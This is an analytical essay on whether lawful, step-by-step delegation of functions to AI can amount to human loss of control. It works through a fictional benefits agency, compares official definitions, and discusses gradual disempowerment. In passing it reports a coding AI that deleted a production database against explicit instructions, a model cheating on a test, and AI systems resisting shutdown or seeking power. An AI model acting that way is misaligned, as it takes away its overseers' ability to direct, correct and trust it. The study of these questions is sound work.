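# Defining human loss of control when every handover of authority was authorised

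## The question and a case to work with

In writing about AI, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct what an AI system does. In the typical story, a system escapes its operators or works against them. But people can also lawfully hand work to AI systems, one job at a time, until they still have every legal right they began with but little power to change what happens. A function here means a continuing job of a society or an organisation, such as paying benefits, choosing military targets or setting a budget. An authorised handover is the transfer of a function to an AI system, approved by whoever had the legal right to approve it. The question is whether a series of authorised handovers can add up to humans losing control, and what would have to be true for someone to say so. The answer depends partly on the facts and partly on what "control" means, so it helps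 to hold the facts fixed.

### The benefits agency

The following case is fictional. A benefits agency with 4,000 caseworkers takes on AI in steps over eight years.

| Year | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drafts letters | 4,000 caseworkers decide the cases |
| 2 | Recommends a decision in each case | Staff approve the recommendations, at six minutes each |
| 4 | Recommends a decision in each case | 600 staff approve, at 40 seconds each |
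| 6 | Decides the cases; drafts the eligibility rules, with alternatives | 60 staff audit the decisions; the minister chooses among the drafts |
| 8 | Decides the cases; produces a single draft of the rules and the budget | The minister signs the draft |

Parliament approved every step, and payments became more accurate. The minister may revoke everything with a one-line order.

The agency's capacity to approve decisions rose while its staff fell by 85 per cent, because each person spent a ninth as long on each case. At the earlier pace of six minutes per decision, all 4,000 caseworkers could approve 40,000 decisions an hour. At 40 seconds per decision, the 600 caseworkers in year 4 could approve 54,000.

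By year 8 nobody has broken a rule and no AI system has rebelled, yet it is unclear who runs the agency. It could be the minister, who signs the rules and the budget and could end the arrangement within hours. It could also be the AI system, which decides the cases, writes both the rules and the budget, and gives the minister only one text to sign. If people have lost control, this was a passive loss of control, meaning one that comes from people delegating or ceasing to check, without any AI system resisting them. The question is only whether they have lost control. The better payments do not settle it, because people can lose control of something and be better off for it.

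### Legal control and actual control

Legal (*de jure*) control is the recognised right to decide, to overrule and to take a function back. It comes from constitutions, statutes and contracts, and reading them usually shows who has it. In the agency it has hardly changed in eight years. Parliament can still repeal what it passed, and the minister can still revoke every delegation. Legislatures have long handed work to people who understand it better, which is why Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, turns to administrative law for guidance on AI. That body of law governs agencies that are more expert than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that may have drifted from their original goals.

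Actual control (*de facto*) is the ability to make a function go the way one chooses, whatever the law says. No document establishes it, so one has to work out what would happen if somebody tried. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes two ways in which an AI system's influence can exceed its formal authority. The system may have technical access that nobody authorised, or it may influence the person who holds the right to decide. Only the second applies at the agency, where the AI system has no right to make rules and the minister signs the rules that it drafts. The puzzle is that legal control of the agency is intact while actual control is in doubt. Economists have a formal theory of this gap, but it isn't needed to state the puzzle.

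### What control is

Calling actual control an ability does not specify which ability it is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long discussions of AI loss of control seldom define control first. Most of these discussions, like most official definitions, concern a failure to constrain an AI system. The paper focuses instead on what people can still do. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. An entity is the person, company or whole research community that sets the goal, and a system is whatever the entity uses to reach it. The two can overlap. In year 0 the ministry is an entity and its caseworkers are part of its system, but each caseworker is also an entity with their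 own goals.

Each qualification in the definition excludes something different. Nobody has control over the goal of travelling faster than light, because it is unattainable, or the goal of winning an honest lottery, because nobody can achieve it reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it happens whatever anyone does.

The sunrise condition matters for the agency because by year 8 accurate payments arrive whether or not the minister comes to work, so their arrival is poor evidence that the minister controls anything. But payments arriving without the minister don't show a lack of control either. A thermostat, Chin and colleagues' standard example of a simple system, holds a room at 20 degrees while its owner sleeps. Unlike a person watching the sun rise, the owner can turn the dial to 22 and get 22. Accurate payments therefore prove little about control until somebody wants something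 other than what the AI system already delivers.

Chin and colleagues go on to name four requirements for being in control, and the agency puts each of them under a different strain.

An entity must be able to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop making sense. It can lose this ability completely, as when a government cannot convene, or in one area only, as when a parliament deadlocks on a single bill. The ability can also become rigid. An organisation may buy an expensive AI system that works well towards one set of goals, then find it too expensive to change those goals. Chin and colleagues also describe organisations that adopt goals an AI system has recommended without checking them against their own priorities. What the organisation says it wants can then drift from what it values "without any single decision being clearly wrong". This closely resembles the agency between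 years 6 and 8, when the minister moves from choosing among drafts to signing one, and no particular signature looks like a mistake.

Achieving a goal takes a repeated loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which each round can use the results of the last. In year 0, a caseworker read the file, made the decision and started the payment. By year 6, the AI system runs the whole loop for individual cases, and the ministry's only remaining sensing of its own is done by the 60 auditors. In the years between, people stayed in the loop as approvers, and how effective their oversight was depends on what they did with their 40 seconds. Chin and colleagues describe an approval process that failed in May 2026. On the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler that it called a "tank", with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly generated. Seven people took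 part in a four-stage approval, but some of them signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval. Quick agreement doesn't prove that control has been lost, though, because 40 seconds may be plenty for an easy case. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which concerns people's everyday use of language models, treats deference to an AI system as neither a sure sign of disempowerment nor a problem in itself.

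The system must also have enough capacity to respond to the range of conditions it may face. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may lack the capacity for a blizzard. Chin and colleagues count only what a system will actually do, not what it could do, so a heater set never to run at full power also fails in the blizzard. Their example of capacity lost to AI is the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine ones in under two minutes, against eleven for a human agent. Klarna shrank its workforce. Service then got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and began to rehire. The agency has cut much deeper, though nobody notices the lost capacity as long as the AI system works as intended. Sixty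 people taking six minutes over each case would get through 600 an hour, whereas the original 4,000 would have managed 40,000.

Finally, what each part of a system does must serve the goal of the whole. Chin and colleagues call this alignment, and it does not require every part to share the same aims. A delivery driver can be aligned with the company without caring about its growth, as long as the parcels arrive. Alignment fails when a part pursues a stand-in for the real goal, as when a driver who earns a bonus for each parcel scanned at the door scans the parcels and keeps them. Chin and colleagues also give a real case from benefits administration. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag high-risk claimants, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud.

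For the invented agency, accuracy is the stand-in to worry about. A payment is accurate when it matches the rules, and from year 6 the AI system drafts the rules. The improvement between years 0 and 4 is evidence that the system served the ministry's purposes, because people had written the standard it met. The accuracy figure for year 8 shows only that the system applies its own drafts consistently, not whether the minister or the public would have wanted those drafts.

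### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

Goals come in levels. At the bottom are operational goals, which are procedural and easy to check, such as deciding one claim correctly. Tactical goals are broader and serve strategic ones, which are long-term, rather vague, and hard to prove wrong when someone sets them. Above all of these Chin and colleagues place ideals, the ends that explain why anyone bothers with the rest. In the agency one might put single claims at the operational level, the eligibility rules at the tactical level and the budget at the strategic level, with something like "nobody goes hungry" as the ideal. (The sorting depends on who does it. To the claimant, one claim may be the most strategic thing in the world.)

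An entity has control over particular goals at particular levels, which Chin and colleagues express with a function. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that would reliably bring it about. An entity controls the goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". It can therefore control one goal and not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock but not each sheep. Giving up control of a lower-level goal can even strengthen control of a higher-level one. This is the best argument for what the agency did in its first four years, when the caseworkers lost control of individual claims and the ministry came closer to its goal of paying people correctly.

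Loss of control can also spread from low-level goals to higher-level ones. In the agency, the handovers began with letters and claims, then extended to eligibility rules and finally to the budget. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to let AI set low-level goals, with checks, but to keep it in an advisory role for high-level ones, because errors in a strategic goal take so long to show. By year 8 the agency no longer follows that advice in practice, although on paper the AI system still only advises. The minister has a system that can pay claims according to the rules in force. The minister is also entitled to set the goal of paying claims according to rules that the ministry has worked out for itself, but the facts of the case do not show that anything left in the ministry could achieve it.

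The question "have humans lost control of the agency?" is incomplete until it specifies which humans and which goals. The caseworkers lost control of claims by year 6 at the latest. The minister did not lose control of claims in the same sense, having never decided one. Specifying the humans and goals also answers the common objection that nobody controls a large institution anyway, so there is nothing to lose. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold a similar view, that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who can observe an institution and reliably nudge it towards a chosen result has imperfect but real control, and that without the word "control" we could not distinguish that person from someone who has no such power. The minister's control should therefore be compared with what ministers could get the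 agency to do in year 0, when their control was already limited.

The account has two gaps. First, Chin and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for "reliably" or "plausibly" and leave both to context, so two careful people could apply the definition to the same agency and disagree. Second, none of the four requirements concerns approval, so a minister who cannot reset the agency's goals has lost control of them whether Parliament voted for the arrangement or a hacker imposed it. Anyone who thinks consent makes a difference needs a further argument.

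### Gradual disempowerment

The agency is one office in one state, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider what happens when similar changes run through a whole society. They call the result gradual disempowerment, meaning the erosion of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation. They do not assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities or AI systems that plot to gain power. Rob Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with co-author David Duvenaud, described the claim as holding even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' instructions.

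The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. Two things keep them serving people. People exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do their work, and an institution that fails its people badly enough eventually collapses. The web version of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development* calls this second mechanism implicit alignment, and remarks that its importance is hard to see because nobody has ever seen it missing.

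If AI does the work better or more cheaply, institutions stop needing people and the implicit alignment weakens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that explicit control weakens with it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The damage also spreads, because companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the gains on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Eventually people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues expect that condition to be permanent, and count it as an existential catastrophe even if nobody attacks anyone.

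Their distinction helps identify a change in the agency that does not appear in the statute book. In year 0, the minister relied on thousands of people to carry out orders. They could object to a cruel rule, apply it leniently, talk to a journalist or resign, so a minister who wanted a rule to work had to write one they would apply. No law created this check, so nobody had to repeal one to remove it. It shrank as the staff fell from 4,000 to 600 to 60, while Parliament voted on other matters. But the same discretion also let caseworkers misapply fair rules, and payments became more accurate as they left.

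People would still be working during much of such a process. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI, and that these teams may be more efficient while their output moves away from what people alone would have valued. Years 2 and 4 of the agency fit at least the efficiency part of that description.

The strength of the argument depends mostly on the step from implicit to explicit. Kulveit and colleagues support this step by reasoning about incentives, and they say cautiously that institutions "might drift" from what people want. Someone who believes that voters and ministers can keep an institution on course by orders alone will reject the step, and can point to the one-line order that the minister still has the right to sign. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies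 a different assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption. This assumption is a serious dependency for a forecast about civilisation, but it matters less for the agency, where the handovers have already happened and a halt in AI progress would not bring the caseworkers back.

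## Which existing definitions cover an authorised handover

Expert panels and lawmakers have defined loss of control several times since 2025, mostly with a runaway AI system in mind. A few words in their definitions determine whether the benefits agency in year 8 counts as a case of it, and those words differ between definitions.

Three of the definitions come from scientific assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) drew on 96 experts to summarise current knowledge for governments. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed the definition of loss of control. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

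The others appear in rules, or proposed rules, for companies that develop AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for several dangers, including loss of control. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lists loss of control among them.

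| Definition | Key words | What it turns on | Does the agency count in year 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Congress, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", or any of six alternatives | Disobedience by the system | No |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | "loss of control of a foundation model", as a risk from "malicious uses and malfunctions" | Mostly disobedience by the system | Almost certainly not |
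| European Commission, Code of Practice | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | What people can still do | Unclear: the minister can shut the model down but may not be able to direct it |
| Bengio, 2025 safety report | "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | What people can still do, and the chance of recovery | Probably not |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 safety report | regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | What people can still do, and the chance of recovery | Perhaps on the wording, but the chapter sets passive loss aside |
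| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 Singapore Consensus | "no clear path to regaining control", including by "passively ceding control" | What people can still do, and the chance of recovery | Possibly: the cause qualifies, the rest depends on recovery |

### Disobedience by the system

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the longest definition, with seven alternatives. An AI system meets the definition if it acts against its instructions or programming, deviates from rules that people have set, or alters rules or safety constraints "without authorization". It also qualifies if it operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals other than the intended ones, subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms, or otherwise behaves unpredictably so as to harm humanity.

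The agency's AI system does none of these things. It writes the eligibility rules, but the minister signs them, so it has altered no rule without authorisation. It works within the scope that Parliament approved. Oversight shrank because the ministry cut its staff, and the system did nothing to evade the people who remained. The alternative about goals comes closest. If the drafts had drifted from what the ministry wanted, someone could argue that the system was pursuing goals nobody intended. But the minister signed every draft, and a signature is the usual evidence of a minister's intent.

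Better drafting would not fix this, because every alternative except the one about unpredictable harm compares what the system does with what people told, allowed or meant it to do. Each time Parliament extends the system's authority, it also changes the standard the system is judged by, so a perfectly obedient system never departs from that standard, however much it ends up running. This would be true even if Parliament handed over the entire government in one afternoon.

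The bill does cover some much smaller events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a review from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. Although the company regained control easily, the incident is a loss-of-control scenario under the bill, while the agency's case is not.

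California's law also appears not to cover an authorised handover. The legislature's findings treat loss of control as a risk from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and an authorised handover is neither. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, the law addresses an AI's ability to "evade the control of its developer or user", and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Lawmakers also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. None of this describes a benefits agency whose payments have become more accurate.

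### What people can still do, and whether they can recover

The European Commission's definition could in principle cover an authorised handover. It concerns an ability that people have or lack, and people can lose an ability through neglect as well as defeat, so the definition does not require disobedience.

Whether the definition covers this case depends partly on how its "or" is read. If losing any one of the three abilities is enough, the minister's doubtful ability to direct the system may qualify. If people must have lost all three, the case doesn't qualify, because the minister can still shut the model down. A more basic difficulty is that the definition concerns control of a model. The minister could switch the model off but would have almost nobody left to pay claims, and so doesn't control the function.

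The Commission plainly had misbehaving models in mind. Its examples of possible sources of the risk include deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, but not delegation. A separate list, of sources of systemic risk in general, does include the level of human oversight. The code's duties also fall on developers, so a ministry that delegates too much does not breach it. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

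The scientific assessments also consider whether control can be recovered. In Bengio (2025), loss of control requires that AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" with "no clear path to regaining control". The same report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. By that standard, the minister still has some control through the revocation order and the 60 auditors. It is doubtful, however, whether the minister could tell when the system was acting in unwanted ways, because the auditors only check its decisions against rules that it drafted.

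Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 wording, "no clear path", left it uncertain whether a loss counts when people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report settles this by counting cases where regaining control is "extremely costly". The agency has a clear path, which is to revoke the delegations and then hire and train nearly 4,000 caseworkers. This would take a long time, and claimants would need paying in the meantime. The agency therefore fails the 2025 recovery condition but might meet the 2026 one, depending on how much disruption people could bear. To count as a loss of control, it would also have to be outside anyone's control in the first place.

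### Active and passive loss

Bengio's 2025 report also sorts scenarios by what the AI system does. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed them to do this, or the behaviour may be unintended. The agency may have suffered passive loss of control, for which Bengio describes several causes. AI systems' decisions may be too opaque, fast or complex for meaningful oversight, or the systems may leave people little incentive to oversee them. People may also trust the systems and not be required to check them. Bengio connects this with research on automation bias, the tendency to rely complacently on an automated system's recommendations. Competition can add to the problem by pushing companies and governments to delegate more than they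 otherwise would.

The agency fits this description closely. By year 4 its approvers had 40 seconds for each case. By year 6 the ministry had stopped asking for approvals, and the better payment figures gave it a reason to trust the system.

The category does not fit easily with the report's own definition, though. Someone who has merely stopped checking can start again, which looks like a clear path to regaining control. A passive scenario therefore meets the definition only if something else has happened in the meantime, for example if everyone who knew how to check has left. Bengio does not pursue the point and devotes the rest of the chapter to active loss, which had received more attention from researchers.

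The 2026 report keeps the distinction but moves passive loss into a footnote. Bengio and colleagues describe it there as the broad adoption of AI undermining human control through over-reliance "for decision-making or other important societal functions". They add that a chapter on human autonomy partly covers similar scenarios, but that chapter is mostly about individuals. For example, it reports that clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both findings are relevant to the agency's approvers in year 4, but neither measures whether an institution can still change course. The chapter addresses institutions only in its discussion of missing evidence, where Bengio and colleagues call the wider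 effects "highly speculative".

The loss-of-control chapter lists three factors that would have to be present: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI system the opportunity. The revised wording on recovery would fit the agency better than the old wording, but the agency's system has shown no harmful propensity, so the chapter is about a different kind of case.

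By contrast, Bengio and colleagues' Singapore Consensus, published five months later, explicitly includes scenarios in which people passively cede control, though it keeps the older phrase about having no clear path to recovery. It also counts gradual disempowerment as a route to loss of control, citing Kulveit and colleagues. Of the six definitions, this is the only one that plainly accepts an authorised handover as a cause. The agency would still have to meet the definition's other conditions, and the Consensus provides no way to check whether an institution meets them. Its proposals for measuring the risk mostly concern what AI models can do and tend to do.

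### Two reviews that leave handovers out

Stix and colleagues found the existing definitions too varied to act on, so they examined scenarios instead, starting with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept scenarios that described in detail how events might unfold and that fitted at least one of four official definitions, which left 40. Only 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

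They placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From the result they derived three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion that they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
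- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The distinction between severity and persistence is conceptually useful, because an outcome can be terrible but brief, or mild but impossible to stop. In practice, Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a proxy for both and gave each scenario the same figure on each axis, because the literature rarely had enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy.

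Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of the review in a footnote, citing their method and the "uncertain nature" of disempowerment. The method would have trouble with it because every scenario needed a damage estimate, and the agency has no damage to estimate, since its payments have improved. Persistence describes how hard it is to stop a harm, so the agency could not be placed on the chart even if it were impossible to take back control of it. Stix and colleagues state that they count only negative outcomes as loss-of-control scenarios.

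Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, made a different exclusion. They build on computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's four types of control. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally; under implicit control, it applies common sense to them; under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want; and under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Yampolskiy argued that full delegation would itself lead to loss of control, because the system would no longer be following human commands or intentions.

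Uuk and colleagues count only failures of implicit or intention-based control as loss of control. They exclude delegated control because it raises "distinct safety challenges" outside their scope. They also exclude passive loss and concentrate on AI systems that seek power, because they consider a system that resists correction the hardest to recover from. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control in this narrower sense "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

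None of the 19 studies provides evidence about the agency, where the handover does not require the AI system to deceive anyone or preserve itself. Because of its exclusions, the review is not evidence that loss of control in general is only weakly plausible, though it will sometimes be read that way.

Delegated control in this sense also differs from an authorised handover, because the system acts on approval it presumes rather than approval somebody has actually given. The agency has some of each by year 8. Parliament approved the system's role, but when the system writes a single draft of the budget, it has to presume what the minister would choose.

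### Which humans

The definitions also differ in whose control they cover. Bengio's 2025 report refers to "anyone's" control, the Singapore Consensus to "human control", the European Commission to "humans", and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to "human designers or operators". Uuk and colleagues take the developer's viewpoint. None of them singles out citizens or the people whose claims an AI system decides.

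"Anyone's" is the hardest of these to satisfy. Suppose one official in the ministry's technical office could make the AI system draft whatever rules the official liked. The system would then be under someone's control, so the 2025 definition would not apply, even if the minister, Parliament and every claimant had no influence left. Nor would it apply to a dictator with an obedient AI system. This may be the right result for a report about AI systems that escape everybody, but it is the wrong result for someone who has to say whether a minister or an electorate still runs an agency.

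"Humans" is vaguer. It could mean at least one person, the people with the legal right to decide, or humanity as a whole. There is a similar ambiguity in the 2025 report's definition of misalignment as an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions. The report acknowledges that these may be the intentions of developers, operators, users, specific communities or society. A definition of loss of control also needs to address which humans it means.

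What people have lost also matters. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. The paper is about AI systems that seize power, but its distinctions don't depend on how the systems got that power.

Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power over people is roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Such power doesn't always disempower anyone. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that one factor is whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. The agency's AI system has a good deal of power over claimants, who must follow its rules to eat. Parliament's approval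 counts in favour of that power being legitimate, but nobody independently examines the rules, which counts against it even if the system has never treated a claimant badly.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to do things, particularly to build a decent life with food, shelter and social connections. The agency has probably made most claimants better off, since they now receive the correct amount, though some of the dismissed caseworkers may be worse off.

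Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales applies the term to the whole species, so even a single dictator ruling on a whim would prevent it, because a human would still be deciding. One benefits agency can't disenfranchise humanity, but the same idea on a smaller scale describes what may have gone wrong there, where people who used to shape the rules and the budget now sign them or live under them. A definition based on harm would cover claimants who go hungry, but it may not cover claimants who are better fed than ever and have lost all influence over the rules.

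### Narrow or broad

The case for narrow definitions is mostly practical. A duty to report incidents only works if people can identify when an incident happened and which system was involved. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in its testing programme, and a company facing that penalty should be able to tell what the testers are looking for. Developers can test whether a model resists shutdown before they release it, but they can't test what a ministry will do with it over eight years.

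Stix and colleagues also worry that using the term for events that fall short of loss of control would be "crying wolf" and could make the whole danger seem remote and speculative. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a shorter summary of the review, therefore recommends that laws distinguish the three degrees, since treating them alike can lead to overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones.

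This is a good argument for leaving out trivial malfunctions but a weaker one for leaving out passive loss. Stix and colleagues observe that a model that cheats on a test arguably already meets the European Commission's definition, because its user can't reliably direct it. Excluding authorised handovers would not rule out that case. Including them would create a separate risk of false alarms, because almost any delegation looks a little like a handover.

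The best case for a broad definition comes from safety engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies a method that treats people, machines and organisations as parts of one control structure. On this view, control has failed when the whole structure operates outside its safety constraints, which are limits that people set in advance. This can happen even when every AI system in the structure operates exactly as its developers trained it to, because the fault may lie in how the parts fit together. At the agency, the AI system writes rules, the minister signs them and the auditors check decisions against them. A rule that fails claimants could pass through all three even though each does its job.

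The method has limits in a case like this. Barrett and colleagues developed it for a simple control system and left for later work any system that has no single controller or in which people and AI share control. The agency may well be such a system. The method also requires somebody to state the constraints. For a benefits agency, one constraint might be that no eligible household waits more than a month for its money, and by year 8 the AI system would probably draft that constraint too.

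Even so, a broad definition is the right one for the agency. Narrow definitions mostly establish whether an AI system misbehaved, which is already known not to have happened in this case. The Singapore Consensus is the best official starting point, because its definition can include a loss caused by an authorised handover. Anyone using it must specify whose control is at stake, over which function, and how hard recovery must be before a loss counts. They also need a way to distinguish serious handovers from ordinary ones, such as a ministry buying payroll software, which would otherwise count as a loss of control.

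## Separating legal control from actual control

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that a political master facing trained officials was like a dilettante facing experts. The master has the right to give any order, but the officials know far more about which orders would work, because each works in a small, strictly defined field and keeps learning about it, as Quillette's *Inevitable Clash of Politicians and Bureaucrats* (2019) explains in a summary of Weber. Officials can therefore gain control without disobeying anyone, even if a minister signs everything they draft. Weber wrote that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance" (quoted in Beetham's *Bureaucracy*, 1997). His reason was that bureaucracy could handle the complex administration of a mass industrial society as nothing else could.

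The officials described in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* (Weber, 1922), an extract from *Economy and Society*, also had some legal protection, because disciplinary procedures and secure careers limited a superior's arbitrary power over them. The benefits agency's AI system has no such protection, because the minister can end its role with a one-line order. Whatever power it has comes from information the minister lacks. Weber hoped for political leaders strong enough to take charge of the bureaucracy, but that would be little help at the agency, because being forceful would not improve a minister's knowledge of the eligibility rules.

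In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot described a similar gap at the top of the British state. He separated the "dignified" parts of the constitution, which win people's loyalty, from the "efficient" parts, which govern. Queen Victoria belonged to the dignified part and the cabinet to the efficient part. In law the Queen could refuse any bill, yet Bagehot thought she would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. This power had moved over generations without any statute removing it, so someone who read only the statutes would have missed the change.

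By year 8 the minister's signature may have become dignified in the same way. But the power that left the monarchy went to ministers whom the House of Commons could remove, so people governed Britain throughout. A gap between legal and actual control, which is common, therefore doesn't by itself show that humans have lost control of anything. That also depends on where the power went and whether anyone could get it back.

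### A model of formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a simple model that can measure the gap, which Weber and Bagehot did not try to do. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. These terms correspond closely to legal and actual control.

A principal has the right to choose one project from several, or none. An agent investigates the projects and recommends one. At first all the projects look alike to both of them. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability *e*. Either can raise their own probability through effort, at an increasing cost. There are then three possibilities:

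- The principal is informed, and picks the project that suits the principal best, whatever the agent recommends.
- Only the agent is informed. The agent recommends its own favourite, and the principal accepts.
- Neither is informed, and nothing happens.

In the middle case, the principal accepts the agent's choice because at least one project is so bad that picking blindly would be a mistake, while the agent's favourite is usually worth something to the principal too. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1−*E*)*e*, which measures the agent's real authority. The principal keeps the right to overrule throughout but has no good reason to use it in this case.

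How much the principal gains from this depends on congruence, the degree to which the agent's preferred option also suits the principal. Aghion and Tirole write congruence as α, which is above 0 and at most 1. If the principal's favourite project would pay the principal *B*, the agent's favourite pays the principal α*B* on average. In the simplest version, each party has one project worth considering, and α is the probability that both have the same one. The principal's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of gathering information, is *EB* + (1−*E*)*e*α*B*.

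### The agency in numbers

At the agency, the minister is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Consider the eligibility rules, which the system starts to draft in year 6. Suppose that the minister can still judge most of the alternatives that year, but by year 8 almost never can, while the system has become much better at finding options. Congruence stays at 0.9 and the best payoff is 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

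| | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the minister is informed, and so chooses (*E*) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the AI system is informed (*e*) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the AI system's choice prevails, (1−*E*)*e* | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Chance that neither is informed and no rule changes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Minister's expected payoff | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The law on who makes the rules has not changed, but the system's real authority rises from 0.20 to about 0.90. The minister therefore decides less, despite being better served.

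A sensible minister, not just a lazy one, would put less effort into finding out, even if finding out were as easy as before, because the benefit shrinks. In the model, a small increase in *E* is worth (1−α*e*)*B* per unit to the principal, and with these numbers that value falls from 0.55 in year 6 to about 0.15 in year 8. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgent decisions among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and the agency's approvers faced both in year 4.

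The model also gives a value for the legal right itself. If Parliament transferred the right to make rules to the AI system outright, the system would choose whenever it was informed, and the minister's suggestion would count only when the system was not. With *E* and *e* unchanged, the minister's expected payoff would fall from 0.78 to 0.75 in year 6, but only from 0.862 to 0.858 in year 8. The difference is *Ee*(1−α)*B*, because the right to overrule matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. By year 8 this almost never happens, so the minister's right, though legally intact, is worth less than half a per cent of the best payoff.

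That low value depends partly on congruence staying high. If congruence dropped to 0.3, the minister's expected payoff would fall by 0.12 in year 6 and by 0.54 in year 8. In year 8 the minister gets better results on average than in year 6, but would lose much more if the system's drafts stopped suiting the ministry.

### Authority on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can give an agent an irrevocable right to decide. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), argue that this is impossible inside an organisation, because a boss can always overturn a delegated decision and courts won't enforce a promise not to. A subordinate therefore keeps a delegated right only as long as the boss allows it. To give up the right permanently, the boss has to move the activity outside the organisation, for example by selling a division.

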